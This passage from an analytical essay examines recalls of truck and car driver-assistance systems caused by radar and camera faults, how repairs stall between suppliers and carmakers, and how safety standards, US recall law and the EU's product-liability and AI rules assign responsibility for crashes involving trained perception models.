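A correct detector can fail because someone installed it badly. Altec, which builds aerial lifts and digger derricks on other companies' trucks, moved the front radar on some trucks to fit a bumper and did not recalibrate Bendix's automatic braking system afterwards. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V541* (2026), an audit in June 2026 revealed the mistake, which affected 55 trucks built since December 2019. Altec had received no complaints, probably because drivers seldom need emergency braking and may not notice that it starts late.

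Altec reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V247* (2026) that it had installed the radar upside down on other trucks. Workers noticed this on one truck in February 2026, and a month later an owner complained that cruise control and automatic braking were interfering with driving. Although Altec caused the fault, it tells owners to inspect the radar and, if it is upside down, to take the truck to the chassis maker's dealer, which has the skills and equipment to correct it.

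Retraining a model would have been the wrong repair for two faults in vehicles made by Isuzu and Hyundai. Isuzu recalled trucks sold under the Isuzu, Chevrolet and Hino names because nobody had recalibrated their cameras and brake controllers after a modification lengthened their frames, according to CarComplaintData's *Recall 23V017000* (2023). Hyundai had a similar problem with the Genesis G90, whose corner radar could detect a vehicle that was not there. The remedy was a new front bumper beam (CarComplaintData, 2025).

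A supplier and an integrator can also cause a fault together. On 1 December 2025, workers at an International factory found that two electric trucks did not hold their brakes on a hill. Within a day, the company traced this to a recent update of the Bendix brake controller, and changing one parameter restored the function. It did not realise until 6 January that diesel trucks might be affected too. In 204 of them, adaptive cruise control could not apply the brakes and gave no warning, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V084* (2026). International had looked first at the trucks that showed the symptom, although the update had reached others.

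Integrators can also hide a supplier's fault. Suppose a detector sometimes reports a car that is not there, but never in more than four images in a row. The integrator can stop the false braking by requiring the detector to report a car in five consecutive images, instead of three, before the vehicle brakes. At 30 images a second, this delays braking for real cars by 0.07 seconds, or about two metres at 65 mph. The false detections continue, but they no longer cause complaints, so the supplier has no reason to retrain the detector. If a later version reports a nonexistent car in six consecutive images, the false braking returns and looks like a new defect.

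### Why repairs stall between companies

A carmaker may have the supplier's detector only as a compiled file, which its engineers can run but not retrain. Even with the weights, the engineers would need the training data, which may include recordings from the carmaker's competitors. The licence may also forbid changes. The carmaker can restrict or switch off the function, but it must wait for the supplier to improve the model.

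The supplier may have to wait for the carmaker in turn, because the recordings that show the failure belong to the carmaker or contain owners' personal data. In the earlier example, a fleet of 3,000 units had 3 failures a day, and the operator recognised the defect after three. Suppose six brands each have 500 of those units. If they all report failures to the supplier, it learns of three in a day on average. If each brand studies only its own cars, about seven failures occur before any brand has three. If no brand warns the others, 18 occur before all six have recognised the defect.

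When a supplier sells the same model to several car brands, a repaired model has to work in every brand's cars, which may have different cameras, computers and braking rules. The supplier can test the repair for all the brands before releasing it, which makes the first brand wait, or release separate repairs, which is faster but leaves the supplier with several versions to maintain.

Money also delays repairs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-034* describes a recall of parking-brake modules in which Bendix supplied the new parts and reimbursed the vehicle makers, which contacted owners and reported the repairs. The defective seals came from one of Bendix's suppliers, and Bendix replaced them with seals from another. A carmaker cannot replace a perception model so easily, because its engineers have tuned the rest of the system to that model's errors.

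### Interface agreements, standards and inventories

ISO 26262, the automotive safety standard, requires a development interface agreement when two companies develop a safety-related system together. The agreement names the people responsible for safety at each company, divides the tasks between the two companies and lists the documents they must exchange. For a front camera, it might make the supplier responsible for testing detection and the carmaker responsible for testing braking on the road.

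Companies that follow the standard routinely make such agreements but seldom publish them, so there is little public evidence of how well they work. Volvo attributed the EC80 defect to inadequate validation in an operational environment, a task that an interface agreement is supposed to assign. Neither Volvo's nor Bendix's account of the recall mentions such an agreement, so the companies may have left this validation out of theirs, or assigned it and done it badly.

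The standard also lets a supplier develop a component without a particular vehicle in mind, as a "safety element out of context". The supplier states its assumptions, such as the camera's height, and the integrator checks that they hold. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. They give the example of an electric motor that a carmaker might install at each wheel, on the rear axle or in several other arrangements. Analysing all of these is more complex than analysing one actual design. A detector has even more possible uses, and the streets where it will be used are harder to describe than an axle.

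ISO 26262 deals mainly with malfunctions. A trained model can misread a scene while the computer and code work as designed, so an agreement that covers only malfunctions may not cover the model's worst errors. To address this gap, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, calls for developers to set safety requirements for the model and its data, support their safety claims with evidence and keep monitoring the model after release. Certification bodies have begun to assess companies against it. A certificate shows that a company has a suitable process, but it is too early to tell whether fleets built this way have fewer defects.

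An inventory of components helps a company find every unit with a defective part. A software bill of materials lists the programs and libraries in a product, with their versions. If the product contains a trained model, the list should also identify the base model, the training data, the weights and the thresholds. The two main formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, can now describe models and datasets.

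The use of software inventories is most advanced in medical devices. American manufacturers of connected medical devices must give the FDA an inventory of each device's software along with its security plan. The inventory need not identify the data used to train the model. American carmakers have no equivalent duty.

An inventory would have helped Bendix find the units it missed until November 2025. It would have helped less in determining whether Paccar's trucks had the defect, because everyone knew they contained the EC80 and engineers still had to work out how each version behaved when the signal was poor.

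A carmaker's contract can require the supplier to deliver a repaired model within a fixed number of days, and to support the model for as long as the carmaker must offer free recall repairs. In return, the carmaker can promise to send recordings of failures promptly. The contract can also give the carmaker access to the weights and training data if the supplier cannot do the work or leaves the market.

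Suppliers have good reason to resist such terms, since their weights and data are their most valuable property. Rustad (2023), in *Products Liability for Software Defects in Driverless Cars*, observes that software companies use licences to disclaim all meaningful warranties and cap their liability. If each dealer visit costs $100, a recall the size of Hyundai's would cost about $42 million. A supplier with damages capped at $2 million would pay less than 5% of that and would have little financial reason to hurry.

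### Vehicle recalls and equipment recalls

American law treats equipment that comes with a new vehicle as part of the vehicle, so the vehicle's manufacturer must remedy a defect in that equipment even if a supplier made it. If several vehicle makers installed the same defective part, the supplier must report the part and each maker must report its own vehicles. NHTSA uses an E in equipment recall numbers and a V in vehicle recall numbers, so the EC80 defect has one E number for Bendix's original recall and a V number for each truck maker's recall.

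The supplier must also tell NHTSA which companies bought the part. In *Important Recall Information* (2021), a letter to a customer about an earlier recall, Bendix said it had done so. The regulator can use this list to check that every brand follows with its own recall. The list does not cover spare parts that those companies have already passed on. Land Line reported that, a year after the main EC80 recall, Mack and Volvo recalled nearly 100 spare controllers as equipment because the parts were not associated with particular trucks.

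Waymo files equipment recalls because it makes the driving system, not the car. Its fifth-generation system drives Jaguar cars, but Jaguar had no part in the school-bus recall. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo described the defective product as driving software. It had not sold the system to anyone, and it left the purchaser field blank. It also left the supplier field blank, so the public record does not show whether any of the software came from another company.

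If Waymo sold its system to carmakers, it would have to name them as purchasers, and each would have to recall its own vehicles. Waymo could probably still repair the software as fast as it does now, but the carmakers would have to decide whether their vehicles had a defect, as Volvo and Paccar did. If a Waymo car came from the factory with defective brakes, Jaguar would have to recall it, and Waymo, as the owner, would receive the recall notice.

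A recall filing does not always identify who caused the fault. Autocar, whose trucks' emergency braking switched off during turns, named its own software in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V746* (2025). Altec also named itself, although the braking system it had failed to recalibrate came from Bendix. Hyundai named the company that made the camera. A count of recalls by component manufacturer would therefore mix companies responsible for the software, the calibration and the hardware.

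For medical devices, the FDA deals mainly with the company that makes the finished device. Its quality rules do not apply directly to companies that make only components, so the device maker has to check its suppliers and obtain what it needs from them by contract.

### Europe's new product liability rules

Recall law gets defects repaired, while liability law determines who compensates the injured. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless, and it expressly counts software as a product. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

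An injured person can claim from the carmaker, and also from the maker of a defective component that the carmaker built in or approved. If both are liable, either may have to pay the full amount and then recover a share from the other. The companies can divide the cost between themselves by contract, but the contract cannot limit what they owe the injured person. A component maker can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the design of the whole car or from the carmaker's instructions. Mobis would presumably rely on this defence if Hyundai had ordered the cautious settings.

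Manufacturers can normally avoid liability if a product probably had no defect when they released it. They lose this defence if the defect results from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, provided updates were within their control. The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but manufacturers that withhold necessary ones may have to pay for the resulting harm. A manufacturer is not liable merely because an owner refused to install an update.

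Proving that a trained model is defective could be too difficult for most claimants. Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that one is likely. A manufacturer that has kept no logs may struggle to rebut the presumption.

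The directive gives less protection to people injured by older products. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or after 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. Someone hurt because of an outdated machine learning model in a 12-year-old car would have to rely on national law, unless a substantial modification had restarted the period. Products that reached the market before the new rules apply remain under the 1985 directive, so most European cars will be outside the new rules for years.

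### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides the main duties between a provider, which puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system in its work. The EU has postponed the strictest duties, which apply to "high-risk" systems. It published the amending law on 24 July 2026, and the law took effect three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new compliance dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

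Medical devices are in the second group if an outside body has to assess them before sale. A manufacturer that sells a diagnostic device under its own name counts as the provider of the AI inside, even if it bought the model. It must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records and monitor the device in use. The manufacturer and its supplier must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt from this requirement, unless they supply a general-purpose model. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build on those models.

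The hospital, as the deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents to the provider. These duties would give the manufacturer the kind of evidence from the field that Bendix lacked until late in the EC80 case. A hospital that substantially modifies the model, for example by retraining it in a way the manufacturer had not planned, becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties.

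Cars are largely outside this system. The act leaves them to the EU's rules on vehicle approval, and requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adds to those rules. The act therefore does not require the written agreement between supplier and provider for a carmaker's pedestrian detector. In December 2025 the Commission proposed treating medical devices in much the same way, which would exempt them from most of the direct duties too.

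### Who should answer for a crash

Many lawyers would hold the manufacturer of the driving system liable, since it chose the design and can remove a defect from every car. The usual objection is that an American claimant must prove that the product was defective, often by showing that a safer design was feasible. Proving this about a trained model can require experts, logs and access to the software. If that costs $200,000 and the claim is worth $30,000, few people will sue. Manufacturers also warn that heavy liability could delay the introduction of cars that crash less often than human drivers do.

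Driver assistance complicates this further because a human is supposed to supervise the system. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned two thirds of the responsibility for a fatal 2019 crash to the driver and one third to Tesla, whose car crashed while Autopilot was in use. Such a division reflects what each party did, but the outcome is hard to predict, and a driver may be unable to pay.

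One option is to make the operator compensate the injured person first. The operator is easier to identify than the supplier or manufacturer, and it decides where the cars drive, employs the remote staff and holds the logs. Britain takes a similar approach to self-driving cars, where the insurer must pay the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Making the operator pay first is fair to the injured person but can be unfair to an operator that bought the system and could not have found the defect. It works only if the operator or its insurer can recover the cost, which depends on the same technical evidence that the injured person lacked.

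Rustad wants strict liability to extend to suppliers of defective software for driverless cars, so that they could no longer use licence terms to avoid it. This would give a supplier like Bendix or Mobis a direct reason to look for defects. But a supplier does not control how others install or tune its software, and would pay for some mistakes like Altec's unless it could prove where the fault arose. Small suppliers may also be unable to pay or to get insurance. The new European directive adopts much of this position, but keeps the carmaker liable alongside the supplier.

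The law professor William Widen and Philip Koopman propose a different test, in which the law would treat the software as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human driver. If the software drove in a way that would be negligent for a person, the manufacturer would be liable. An injured person would need to show only that the car ran a red light, for example, not what went wrong in the model.

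One objection is that human drivers are a poor standard for a machine. A computer never gets tired and can look in every direction, so people may reasonably expect more of it in some situations, while in others it may make a mistake that no person would. The test also applies to one drive at a time, so a court could excuse each of several collisions that together reveal a defect. Fleet-wide defects would still require recalls. With driver assistance, the court would first have to decide whether the person or the computer was driving.

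The January 2026 school-bus violation in Austin shows how the tests differ. A remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that the bus had no active signals, and the car drove on. If it had hit a student, a claimant suing over the product would have to show that the system was defective, perhaps because it relied on one person's answer over its own cameras. A claim against the operator would concern the assistant's mistake and training. Under Widen and Koopman's test, the claimant would only have to show that a careful driver would not pass an extended stop arm. All three claims would be against Waymo. If a contractor had employed the assistant and a carmaker had bought the driving system, the same collision could involve three companies, each with a plausible reason to blame another.
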